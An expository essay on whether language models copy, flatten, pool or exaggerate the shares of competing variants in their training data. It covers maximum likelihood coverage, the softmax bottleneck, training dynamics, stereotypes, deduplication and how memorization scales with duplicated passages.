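People often summarize the bell-curve example by saying that maximum likelihood covers all modes. Li and Malik (2018) put this strongly in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, writing that maximum likelihood "disallows mode dropping". They argue that the best model must give every training example some probability, because the likelihood is the product of these probabilities and a single zero would make the whole product zero.

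This is true but guarantees very little for a language model. Softmax gives every token a positive probability even before training, so no text has zero probability. The relevant question is how small that probability can get. Li and Malik add that a low probability for any example reduces the likelihood, which is also true, but a model can make up for that loss by fitting other examples better.

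Zhong, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage*, constructed a case where maximum likelihood favors a model that almost never produces the rare values. In their data, 98% of the values lie around 0, 1% around 10 and 1% around −10, and each group has a variance of 1. Only two models are available. The first is a single bell curve around 0, and the second has all three peaks but gives them weights of 34%, 33% and 33%. The forward divergence is 1.28 bits for the first and 1.40 for the second, so maximum likelihood picks the first. The two side groups make up 2% of the data but only about a billionth of that model's output.

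The result depends heavily on the details. The single curve loses about 45 nats on each value in a side group, but these values are just rare enough to keep its total loss below the other model's. If the side groups were at ±11 instead of ±10, the single curve's divergence would rise to about 1.58 bits and the other model would fit better. If training could also adjust the weights of the three peaks, it would set them to 98%, 1% and 1%.

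Zhong and colleagues reply that every real model family has limits. They made a dataset in which one group had 400 times as many points as the other, and fitted it with several standard methods. Both expectation–maximization, a classic way to maximize likelihood, and a variational autoencoder, which maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood, missed the small group. A model trained with a forward-KL objective can therefore miss a rare mode completely, but neither result shows how often this happens in language models.

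### What next-token prediction guarantees about rare responses

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived a more precise guarantee in *The Coverage Principle*. It uses the model's coverage profile at N, which is the probability that a response drawn from the data distribution is at least N times less likely under the model than under that distribution. Despite the name, the profile measures failures of coverage, so lower values are better. It matters in practice because developers often draw many answers from a model and keep the best one, and a response that is N times too rare takes about N times as many draws to find.

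A low forward KL divergence only weakly implies good coverage. Chen and colleagues show that, for N greater than e, the failure probability is at most the divergence divided by ln(N/e). For texts with a total divergence of 5 nats, as in the earlier 500-token example, this bound still allows up to 85% of them to be over a thousand times too improbable under the model.

Their main theorem avoids this problem because it guarantees that maximum likelihood achieves good coverage with enough examples, even when the KL divergence is huge or infinite. For simple model families, the bound on failures is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. The proof uses the logarithm in the loss. Each training example that a model makes N times too improbable adds about ln N to the model's loss, so a model with many such failures can't have the highest likelihood.

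The theorem limits the total share of the data to which the model assigns far too little probability, but any particular rare response can still disappear from the model's output. For example, a response that occurs once in 10,000 cases has a 90% chance of never occurring in a sample of 1,000. Maximum likelihood would then set its probability, if unrestricted, to zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite. But the coverage failure would be only 0.0001, the response's share of the data.

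The theorem also permits a lot of conformity. It applies for N of at least 8, so a minority variant's fall from 30% to 4% would not count as a failure at N = 8.

The theorem assumes that the model family contains the true data distribution and that training finds the model with the highest likelihood. Chen and colleagues also analysed ordinary stochastic gradient descent for a simplified linear model, where the guarantee gets worse as texts get longer unless the gradients are normalized. In an experiment that trained a transformer to find paths through graphs, the KL divergence kept improving while coverage sometimes got worse.

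Without the first assumption, the guarantee can fail. Chen and colleagues consider two kinds of prompt, one common and one rare, for which the data split evenly between two answers. Training selects one of two models. In one setting that their construction allows, about one prompt in 220 is rare. The first model is right on rare prompts but gives one of the answers 18% instead of 50% on common ones. The second is exactly right on common prompts but gives one of the answers only 0.05% on rare ones, a thousandfold error. The first model's average divergence is about 0.25 nats and the second's is about 0.014, so with enough data maximum likelihood selects the second.

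This problem doesn't arise for model families that are convex in a suitable sense, where the chosen model's coverage is nearly as good as that of the member with the lowest KL divergence. Neural networks generally aren't convex in this sense. Chen and colleagues also propose selecting among trained models by a tournament, which favours the model that least often gives a text a far lower probability than some rival does.

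### The width of the output layer

The last layer of a language model limits which distributions the model can represent. Each token's logit is the dot product of the token's output vector and the model's internal vector. The internal vector usually has a few thousand entries, while the vocabulary has tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. If we put the logits in a table with one row per context and one column per token, the table's rank can't exceed the width of the internal vector. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the true log-probabilities have a sufficiently higher rank than this, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is.

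*Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* (Chang and McCallum, 2022) illustrates the problem with a jester who must decide whether to bow first to a king or to a woman. "Woman" and "king" should each have about a 40% probability of being the next word, but in this example GPT-2 gives "woman" 50%, "queen" 20% and "man" 10%.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that the output vectors form an exact parallelogram, so that "woman" minus "man" equals "queen" minus "king". Then the logits of "woman" and "king" always have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", whatever the internal vector is. In terms of probabilities,

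P(woman) × P(king) = P(queen) × P(man)

The model therefore has to treat sex and rank as if they were independent. If 70% of writers continue with "woman" and 30% with "king", then 70% of the words are female and 70% are commoners, and the fit with the lowest cross-entropy multiplies these shares:

| Word | Share in the data | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| woman | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| king | 0.30 | 0.09 |
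| queen | 0 | 0.21 |
| man | 0 | 0.21 |

This is the bell-curve result with words, since 42% of the output is words that nobody wrote. Blending is also easily mistaken for conformity. Among the outputs that are either "woman" or "king", 84.5% are "woman", the same as under the power rule with f = 2. An experimenter who counted only those two words would report strong conformity, even though "woman" fell from 70% to 49% of the total.

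Trained models don't have exact parallelograms, and the output layer is wide enough for most competing variants. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) proves that an output layer can represent every even split among k tokens if and only if its width is at least 2k. A width of 4,096 is therefore enough for even splits among 2,048 tokens, provided that the output vectors are well placed. *Lost in Backpropagation* proves that a width of two is enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context.

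The most direct evidence comes from *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), which compares models' predictions with the next-token frequencies in their training corpus. To measure how much of the mismatch the output layer causes, the researchers fitted a table of logits of the same rank directly to those frequencies, without a network. The table matched the frequencies far more closely than even the largest models did at the end of training, so the rank limit explains little of the deviation for the contexts in this sample. Whether this holds for a much larger sample is an open question.

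The gradient lost in the output layer may do more harm than the rank limit. *Lost in Backpropagation* reports that this loss is 95 to 99% of the gradient's size in models including GPT-2, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. The researchers also trained a transformer on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A network can represent this language almost perfectly, but with 131,072 symbols the transformer didn't learn it properly at any learning rate they tried, and its texts switched to other symbols. All symbols were equally common, so the failure wasn't a shift towards a majority symbol.

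### A threshold for rare facts

A model can also store only a limited number of facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, invented biographies with five facts per person, such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them with web text. They trained models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters on the mixture and tested whether each model could complete sentences about these people.

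A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from 320,000 biographies until they made up more than a quarter of the training text, and its accuracy began to rise steadily only above 30%. For a model with 410 million parameters, trained on 1.28 million biographies, accuracy was near zero at 30% and jumped to 80% when biographies made up 40% of the text. These ratios cover so many people that, even at 30%, each person in the first experiment accounts for less than one token in a million.

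Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times, and its accuracy was still near zero. The test accepted only the model's most likely answer, which could create an artificial threshold, but Gu and colleagues found a similar transition in the loss.

They explain the threshold as a packing problem. Earlier experiments suggest that models can store about two bits per parameter. Each bit is best used where it lowers the average loss most, and a bit that stores a fact lowers the loss only when that fact comes up. If the fact is too rare, using the bit to model web text lowers the average loss more. A model may therefore fail to learn a set of facts even though it has room for all of them.

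This explanation predicts that larger models have lower thresholds, because they have already learned the most valuable patterns in web text. In an experiment with biographies of varying frequency, the threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.15, close to the predicted 1.28. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts that were roughly 14 times rarer. The explanation also predicts that discarding some biographies can help, because the remaining ones then appear more often. Keeping only half of the biographies, with the total amount of biographical text unchanged, raised the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from almost zero to 37%. Keeping 62.5% of them left accuracy near zero.

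A threshold like this favours common material, but it isn't conformity in the strict sense. Each invented person has only one birth city, so the data contain no rival answer that could gain when the model fails to learn it. The best prediction for an unlearned fact is the average over similar people, which is pooling again. In real text, that would mean guessing a large city for an obscure person.

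The packing argument can be extended to rival answers, though Gu and colleagues didn't test this. Suppose a question has 50 possible answers, and 90% of texts give A while 10% give B. Storing A reduces the loss by about 0.8 bits per bit of storage each time the question comes up, whereas storing B as well reduces it by only about 0.1. Models in some range of sizes should therefore store A alone. Such a model minimizes its loss by giving A 90%, the same share as in the texts, and spreading the other 10% evenly over the remaining 49 answers, which reduces B's share from 10% to 0.2%. An experiment with only two possible answers would miss this effect, because B would get all the probability not given to A.

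## What happens when training stops early or data are scarce

Before training, a language model gives every token roughly the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, "adviser" and "advisor" each start at about 1 in 50,000, an even split. If training stops before they reach 70/30, "adviser" may have only a 60% share, so stopping early can flatten the shares instead of exaggerating them.

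The split takes longer to form when the words are rare. By the gradient formula, the first update to a token's logit is proportional to the token's share of the text minus 1/50,000. A word that makes up 5% of the text gets a large upward update. If "adviser" and "advisor" occur 7 and 3 times per million tokens, both get a very small downward one. The model therefore learns which words are common long before it separates two rare spellings.

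### Word frequencies first, context later

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) tracks this process in 1,418 snapshots of models taken during training. The models included transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and two other architectures, Mamba and RWKV. For each of more than 110,000 words in natural sentences, Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the log-probability the model assigned to the word from three simple statistics: how frequent the word is overall, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how close its meaning is to that of the words before it.

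These statistics explained up to 98% of the variance. At first the influence of overall frequency rises sharply, and the fit is best when that influence peaks. It then falls while the influence of five-word sequences grows, and finally both level off. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that in the Pythia models, the correlation with two- and three-word sequences peaks at about step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. The three architectures behaved so similarly that the order probably comes from the task of predicting text, not from anything special about transformers.

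The 98% correlation shows which statistics a model relies on, but not whether it copies them in proportion or exaggerates them. If a model squared every word's frequency and rescaled the results, its log-probabilities would still correlate perfectly with the true ones. Liu and colleagues found that the direction encoding word frequencies in the output layer forms within a few hundred to a few thousand steps, but they chose its length to fit the corpus, so their result doesn't show whether the model copies in proportion either.

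Overall frequencies can also be a poor guide to which word writers use for a particular meaning. Suppose writers call a snack "biscuit" 600 times and "cookie" 400 times, while other pages use "cookie" 1,600 times for the small files that websites store. "Biscuit" then makes up only 600 of the 2,600 occurrences, or 23%. A model that had learned only overall frequencies would assign a higher probability to "cookie" even for the snack, which writers more often call "biscuit".

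Early in training, a model's predictions also don't depend on who is writing. In the earlier example of newspapers and company websites, a model that has learned only the overall share predicts "adviser" 70% of the time for both. As it learns to recognize newspapers, its prediction for them rises to 90%, their true share. This brings the model closer to the corpus, but someone who tested only newspaper prompts might think it was becoming more conformist.

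Models seem to learn these distinctions from coarse to fine. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found that models trained on an artificial grammar learned broad categories of words before the subgroups within them. For real text, Wang, Yang and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens while a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens (*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, 2026). The loss on a token typically plateaus, drops over a fairly short period and then levels off again. It drops later for rare tokens than for common ones, and later for tokens that the model can predict well only from a long context. If training stops early, the model's predictions are therefore almost final in some contexts, while in others it still predicts the average of some larger category.

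Michaelov and colleagues found that even late in training, models gave words that are common overall more probability than counts of five-word sequences would imply, and that this tendency was stronger in small models. Some of this may improve prediction, because most five-word sequences are rare, which makes their counts noisy, and a word's overall frequency adds useful information.

### Minorities that training reaches late

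A model might also learn a majority's patterns first and a minority's much later. Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, analyse this by splitting the average loss into a part from majority examples, L₁, and a part from minority examples, L₀. Gradient descent follows the combined gradient, and a small step lowers the majority's loss whenever

∇L · ∇L₁ = |∇L₁|² + ∇L₀ · ∇L₁ > 0

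A training step lowers the loss on the majority's examples even if the majority's and minority's gradients point in exactly opposite directions, as long as the majority's gradient is longer. Suppose the minority supplies 3% of the examples and each example contributes a gradient of similar size. The minority's gradient is then about 1/32 as long as the majority's, so nearly every step lowers the majority's loss until the majority's gradient has almost vanished.

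Bachoc and colleagues prove that, for losses that meet certain smoothness and curvature conditions, training steps fail to help the majority only in small regions around the points where the majority's gradient is zero. Inside those regions, training never raises the minority's loss, but progress is slow because the gradients are tiny.

To measure the delay, they used photographs of cars and trucks, only about 3% of which showed cars. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on the trucks alone and then on all the images. On average over 30 runs, the model took another 469 epochs (passes through the data) to get from the majority-only solution to the nearby solution for the full dataset, although its weights changed by only about 0.6%.

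The starting point was deliberately unfavourable, because a network that has seen only trucks can get a perfect score by answering "truck" every time. When training started from random weights, the network needed about 100 epochs to reach 99% accuracy overall and 140, about 40% more, to reach 99% on cars.

The delay was longer in a harder test with ten classes, one of which kept only 1% of its images. ResNet-18 took almost four times as long to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class as to reach 90% overall. For a network with about four times as many parameters, this ratio was about two and a half. When the smaller class kept 80% of its images, there was no delay.

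These results apply to groups that look different, such as cars and trucks, and don't carry over directly to two spellings in the same context. With two spellings, the model has no separate minority features to learn and only has to adjust the difference between two logits. If 97% of writers use A, training raises the model's probability of A from 50% towards 97%, where the updates towards A and B balance, and until then B has more than its 3% share.

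The accuracy score can also make pooling look like conformity, because it counts only the most likely answer. A network that gave every photograph a 97% probability of "truck" and 3% of "car" would match the overall shares exactly but get every car wrong.

The direction of the error can depend on where training starts. Bachoc and colleagues illustrate their theory with a single number x, where the majority's loss is x²/2 and the minority's is 0.01(x − c)²/2. The majority's loss is lowest at x = 0, the minority's at x = c, and the full loss at about x = 0.0099c. If c is positive and training starts at −2c, x passes the majority's optimum just before it reaches the minimum of the full loss. If training started at 3c instead, x would pass the minority's optimum and never reach the majority's, so stopping early would favour the minority.

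The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also matters. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give a simple model in which each step of plain gradient descent removes a fraction of a word's error proportional to the word's frequency. With a step size of 1, the error on a word that makes up 10% of the text would halve in 7 steps, while the error on one that makes up 0.01% would take about 6,900. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, rescales each update by the typical size of the gradient, which largely cancels the effect of frequency. When they trained a small GPT-2 model, plain gradient descent made almost no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.

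This doesn't remove the delay completely. When Bachoc and colleagues repeated the ten-class test with AdamW, a variant of Adam, the network often reached the overall target sooner, but the rare class still lagged far behind. A newer optimizer called Muon may learn common and rare items more evenly. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) proves this for a one-layer model and reports a similar advantage on real text. The order of learning therefore depends partly on the optimizer, even though the loss has the same minimum regardless of which one is used.

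### When stereotypes appear

Stereotypes in text also involve competing variants. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) followed stereotypes through more than 780 model snapshots. One of their tests, CrowS-Pairs, pairs sentences such as "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence a higher log-probability per byte.

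For OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion parameters, the score rose most steeply in the first 6.82% of pretraining. In a separate run that recorded the early steps more closely, it rose from 46% before training to 58% after 20,000 steps, about 1% of a full run. General language ability improved over the same period.

The researchers also counted how often the words in each stereotype occurred near each other in a sample of the corpus. Before training, these counts were unrelated to the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the model tended to prefer the stereotypes whose words were most strongly associated in the corpus, even after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This suggests that the model picked up the associations from the corpus, but it doesn't show that the model amplified them. If writers favoured the stereotype 60/40 in every pair, a perfectly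 proportional copier would still score 100%, because it would give the stereotype the higher probability each time.

A score of 50% isn't always neutral. Before any training, the model scored only 21% on the pairs about religion, although it couldn't have learned any stereotypes yet. This may be because of how different words split into tokens. Changes in the score during training are therefore more informative than its distance from 50%.

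Yahia and colleagues also compared ten Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained with different random seeds. Their overall scores spanned 3.94 percentage points, but their scores on physical appearance spanned 19.44. The wider spread on appearance is probably mostly due to the small sample, since only 72 of the 1,677 pairs concern it. If ten models chose at random on every pair, their scores would typically span about 18 points on those 72 pairs and about 4 on the full set.

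Changing the training data had no simple effect. Across 25 data recipes, removing Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora sometimes gave a result outside the range of either one. On StereoSet, models trained on each corpus alone scored 61.0% and 61.9%, while a model trained on a mixture with 75% from the second corpus scored 63.5%. The 1.6-point gap between the mixture and the higher-scoring corpus could easily be noise rather than amplification, since random seeds alone gave a standard deviation of 0.84 points in the Pythia models.

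### Shares estimated from few examples

Even fully trained models have to estimate some shares from very little text. If 70% of writers use "adviser" and a context occurs n times, independently, the share in the corpus has a standard deviation of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n)

If a variant's true share is 70%, the standard error of its observed share is 14.5 percentage points for ten occurrences and 1.4 for a thousand. The errors go in both directions, so a model that copies the observed share is still proportional on average.

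For a rare variant, the average hides two very different outcomes. A variant with a true share of 5% has a 36% chance of not occurring at all in 20 examples. When it does occur, its average share is 7.8%, which brings the overall average back to 5%. One training run may therefore lose the variant in some contexts and overuse it in others, without any general preference for the majority. (Over many generations of models, such losses can become permanent.)

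A model can reduce this noise by using data from other contexts. The simplest example is a count-based language model, which predicts the next word from the few words before it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) defines a version that drops the oldest word if the corpus doesn't contain the full context, then looks up the shorter context. If necessary, it falls back on the overall word frequencies.

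Neural networks can borrow from other contexts more gradually. Suppose a small company writes "advisor" all ten times the word appears in its documents, while the overall share of that spelling is 30%. An estimate that weights the two equally gives "advisor" 65%. Such pooling usually improves predictions when a context has very few examples, since ten occurrences are weak evidence that a writer never varies. But if the company does always write "advisor", the model will use the wrong spelling about a third of the time.

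More training can't make up for a lack of examples. Bachoc and colleagues trained decision trees on census data in which high-income women made up 3% of the training set. As they added trees, accuracy on these women rose from 55% to 85% for those in the training set, but only from 53% to 60% for those outside it.

More data doesn't remove the problem entirely, because a larger corpus also contains more rare items. Cao and colleagues show that in a simple model with a long tail of rare items, the chance of producing an item that occurred only once in training falls slowly as the data grow.

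### Smoothing and repeated passes

Developers can deliberately make a model less sure of its training examples. One way is label smoothing, which replaces the target of 100% for the token that occurred with a mixture of that target and an even distribution. With two possible labels and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the best prediction for "adviser" becomes

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68

Label smoothing can turn a 70/30 split into 68/32, slightly reducing the majority's share. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a way to counter overconfidence, because it encourages a more even distribution.

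Label smoothing flattens a choice between two labels much more than a choice between two tokens out of thousands. If the smoothing spreads its 10% over 50,000 tokens, "adviser" gets 63%, "advisor" gets 27%, and nearly all of the remaining 10% goes to other words, so the ratio between the two spellings is still almost exactly 70 to 30.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, can either flatten a model's predictions towards even odds or pool them across sources. If it halved all the log-odds, it would follow the power rule with f = 0.5 and lower a prediction of 70% to 60.4%. If the model instead represented each source as an adjustment to the overall log-odds, and weight decay halved only these adjustments, the prediction for "adviser" would fall from 90% to 82% in newspapers and rise from 40% to 55% on company websites, moving both towards the overall 70%.

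Strong weight decay helps when developers must train on the same text many times. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the best weight decay for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens was 1.6, compared with a default of 0.1. The loss fell more slowly at first but dropped quickly near the end, so stopping such a run early could be especially harmful. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that randomly masking training text improves results further when combined with strong weight decay.

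Without such measures, extra passes over the same text eventually harm the model. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that repeated text loses most of its value after a few epochs, and that the loss on new text later starts to rise. The loss on the training text keeps falling while this happens, because the model is memorizing details of individual documents.

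Repeating the training data doesn't by itself make a model favour the majority spelling. If 70 documents with "adviser" and 30 with "advisor" give the model identical context, ten passes turn the counts into 700 and 300, and the best prediction is still 70% "adviser". But real documents differ, so a model can use irrelevant details to memorise which spelling each one used. Similar details in new documents may then lead it to predict "adviser" with 99% confidence in 70% of them and "advisor" with 99% confidence in the rest.

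If those details actually have nothing to do with the spelling, the model's average loss on the new documents is 1.94 nats instead of 0.611. Yet its output contains "adviser" 69.6% of the time, almost the same share as in the corpus. It is badly overconfident without being conformist. (When a model reproduces whole passages that it has seen many times, the shares can change for other reasons.)

Benchmarks may not reveal this problem. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) studied models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, and found that task performance usually began to decline long after the loss on new text began to rise. This makes sense because the probability a model gives its top answer can become far too high without changing which answer ranks first.

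### Which errors pool, flatten or favour the majority

The corpus of newspapers and company websites shows how these errors differ. Newspapers supply 60% of the text, and the table gives the probability of "adviser" in each source and in the output as a whole.

| What the model has learned | Newspapers | Websites | Whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct share in each source | 90% | 40% | 70% |
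| Only the overall share | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Each source's share, but only halfway from an even split | 70% | 45% | 60% |
| Only the newspapers' share | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The evidence is strongest for pooling (second row) as a normal stage of pretraining. Pooling also occurs when a source has too few examples. Flattening (third row) should happen when training has barely begun to separate two rare variants, or when weight decay is too strong. Only the model in the last row makes the majority's form more common overall.

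A model is unlikely to keep predicting 90% for both sources if both are in the training text from the start. The average gradient on the logit of "adviser" is proportional to the gap between the predicted 90% and the observed 70%, so training can lower the prediction everywhere before the model learns to tell the sources apart. A lasting bias towards the newspapers is more plausible if developers train on them first and add only a little website text at the end. A test on newspapers alone can't distinguish pooling from flattening, because both models predict 70% there. On websites, the pooled model predicts 70% and the flattened model predicts 45%.

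## Duplicated text and the copying of long passages

A model learns to copy a mixture that gives more weight to writers who supply more text, and a page counts again each time another site reposts it. Suppose 100 people each write one page, 70 with "adviser" and 30 with "advisor", and 100 other sites repost one of the "advisor" pages. The corpus then has 70 pages with "adviser" and 130 with "advisor", so 65% of the pages use the minority's spelling. A model that copies this share exactly is proportional to the corpus, but it would look strongly anticonformist to anyone who had surveyed the writers.

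Reposting is very common. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, counted repeated 400-character sequences in two web corpora, OpenWebText and C4. Duplicate documents had already been removed from both, yet each still contained millions of sequences with ten or more copies, and some sequences had tens of thousands. Quotations, paragraphs and advertisements recur in pages that otherwise differ.

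### What deduplication does to a variant's share

Developers usually remove duplicates before training. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) first finds identical documents by comparing hashes, short fingerprints computed from the text. It then uses MinHash to group probable near-duplicates, and checks most of these groups by counting the edits needed to turn one text into another.

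Removing exact copies makes frequencies more even. If one version of an article has 70 identical copies and a rival version has 30, deduplication leaves one of each, and the split goes from 70/30 to 50/50. For whole documents this is anticonformist, because the more common version loses more copies. The effect on a spelling depends on how the spelling spread. If 70 people used "adviser" in 70 different articles, deduplication removes none of them. In the example with the reposted page, deduplication restores the writers' own 70/30 split.

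With near-duplicates, the result depends on which copy the pipeline keeps. Suppose the two versions of the article differ only in how they spell "adviser", so the pipeline groups all 100 copies together and keeps one. If it chooses at random, the remaining copy has "adviser" with probability 0.7. The expected share is still 70%, as when a learner copies one random demonstrator, but one of the spellings disappears from this group. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a corpus of European Portuguese, reports that random choice is the default in the software its developers used. *K2-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline that instead favors curated documents over ordinary web pages and recent documents over older ones, so a new spelling could gain share even if it were rare.

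After removing duplicates, some developers put copies back. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that repeats a document 3 times if it originally had 2 to 5 copies, 5 times if it had up to 100, 8 times if it had up to 1,000, and 10 times if it had more. With these weights, 1,400 copies of one version and 600 of another become 10 and 8, so the first version's share falls from 70% to about 56%. The *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) concludes that the common recipes all amount to "a sub-linear reweighting of raw frequencies".

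Deduplication also leaves less text, so developers may train on it more than once. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out that the deduplicated Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens from a corpus of 207 billion, or about 1.45 passes. Extra passes leave the proportions roughly unchanged, so they don't undo the flattening.

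Quality filters also change shares, because they remove more text from some sources than from others. If a filter keeps 60% of the newspaper text and 20% of the company website text in the earlier corpus, newspapers rise from 60% to 82% of the corpus, and the share of "adviser" rises from 70% to 81%. The spelling's share rises because the mix of sources changed, not because the spelling was already common.

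Models seem to follow such shifts. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) made filtered versions of the DCLM web corpus whose word frequencies were closer to those of seven benchmarks, then trained 1.34-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text from each version. Accuracy on the seven benchmarks rose by about 14 percentage points for each one-bit improvement in the match, while average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Benchmark accuracy is only an indirect sign of which words a model prefers, but the result shows that one has to measure a variant's share after filtering, in the text the model saw.

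### Ten copies against one

Because so many repeated passages survive deduplication, Kandpal and colleagues could measure something like a transmission function for them. They studied models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on OpenWebText or C4. They counted the copies of each 100-character sequence in the training data. Then they generated a large amount of text from the models without a prompt, counted how often each sequence appeared, and scaled the counts to an output as large as the training set. A model that drew passages at random from its training data would produce a sequence with d copies d times.

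The measured curves were much steeper than this. On average, models generated a sequence with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Over that range, the rate grew roughly as the cube of the number of copies. This was the first clear sign that language models don't reproduce text in proportion to its frequency, and Kandpal and colleagues called it a new phenomenon worth studying.

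They checked whether the result depended on the details:

- The curve had nearly the same shape for shorter and longer sequences.
- A model with 345 million parameters reproduced more training text than a similar one with 117 million, whatever the number of copies.
- Sampling only from the likeliest tokens, or at a low temperature, produced more copying. But sequences with few copies remained rare under every sampling method.
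- Doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled the copying at nearly every level of duplication. The curve moved up without becoming much steeper, so stopping earlier would not have made it proportional.

A correlation like this could arise partly because text with many copies, such as licence notices and page footers, is also easy to predict. Kandpal and colleagues therefore compared two models with 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4 and the other on a version without repeated passages of 50 or more tokens. In a million samples from each, the first model produced 1,427,212 different 400-character sequences from its training data, about 21 times as many as the second model's 68,090. This comparison is much better evidence than the correlation that repeating a passage in the training data makes a model more likely to reproduce it.

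### Steep, but below the diagonal

Even passages with many copies appeared far less often in the output than in the training data, so the measured curves stay below the diagonal. Conformity requires the common variant to exceed its original share, so these curves don't show it, although their steepness resembles it. Nearly all of the missing probability goes to text that isn't in the corpus, since only about one in 1,000 of the generated 100-character sequences was a copy.

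Counting only the competing outputs gives the opposite impression, as it did with "woman" and "king" in the earlier example. If one passage has ten copies and another has one, the first makes up 91% of their combined copies in the corpus but about 99.9% in the output. However, a licence notice and a news story don't compete for the same place in a document. A test of conformity would need to compare rival versions of the same passage, which Kandpal and colleagues didn't do.

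How much generated text looks copied also depends on the length of the sequences examined. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, found that only 2 to 3% of word pairs were new in text from models trained on Wikipedia, compared with 6% in human text. For sequences of more than six words, however, the models' text had a larger share of new sequences than the human text. The researchers sampled from the 40 most likely words at each step, which may partly explain why the models produced fewer new word pairs. The models rarely copied passages of 100 words or more, and those they did copy usually appeared many times in the training data. Three different models reproduced one passage that appeared 56 times, from a set of formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition.

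Some of the steepness may not be an error. If the same writers produced a second corpus of the same size, an ordinary sentence that occurs once in the first would almost certainly not occur in the second, but a licence notice with ten copies would probably appear about ten times again. A perfect model of the writers would therefore also have a steep curve at low counts. For very common passages, however, its curve should approach the diagonal, and the real curves fall far short of the diagonal there.

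### How small differences compound

The shortfall is easier to understand one token at a time. Suppose a passage has 25 tokens, which is about 100 characters of English. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.99, it completes the passage with probability 0.78. If it gives each one 0.90, the probability is only 0.07, so a 10% difference per token produces an elevenfold difference over the whole passage.

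The factor of 1,000 could arise in the same way. Suppose a model begins a passage that has ten copies exactly ten times as often as a passage that has one. Once it had begun, it would then have to be 100 times as likely to finish the first passage as the second. That takes an average probability per token of 0.99 for the first passage and about 0.82 for the second.

A possible reason the probability per token rises with the number of copies is that the model learns only gradually to distinguish a passage's context from similar ones that continue differently. A few words into a passage, the context usually occurs nowhere else in the corpus, so the same token follows it 100% of the time, whether the passage has one copy or ten. After one copy the model still mostly pools this context with similar ones, and each further copy gives it another training example for separating them. This would explain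 both features of the curve: repeated passages gain quickly, but even at 0.99 per token a passage of 25 tokens loses 22% of its frequency.

Compounding barely affects a choice between two spellings, but in a long passage, a few uncertain tokens are enough to interrupt copying. This suggests a way to prevent it. *Apertus* (2025) used a training loss that skips selected tokens, so the model never learns to predict them from that passage. Verbatim recall of book extracts inserted into the training data stayed at its baseline in models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, however often an extract occurred. The steep curve therefore depends on the training method, and larger models don't necessarily have it.

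### Larger models and controlled numbers of copies

Most studies of duplication rely on copies that were already in the data or test only a few levels, according to *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026). In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) instead chose at random how often to insert each of many texts into a corpus, mostly 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They then trained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Because the number of copies was random, the texts with many copies weren't any easier to predict to begin with than the others.

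More copies of a text led to more memorization, and the larger model needed fewer copies to memorize it. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus, where they made up one-fifth as large a share of the data. A difference in this direction is expected if memorization depends on a text's share of the corpus rather than on the raw number of copies.

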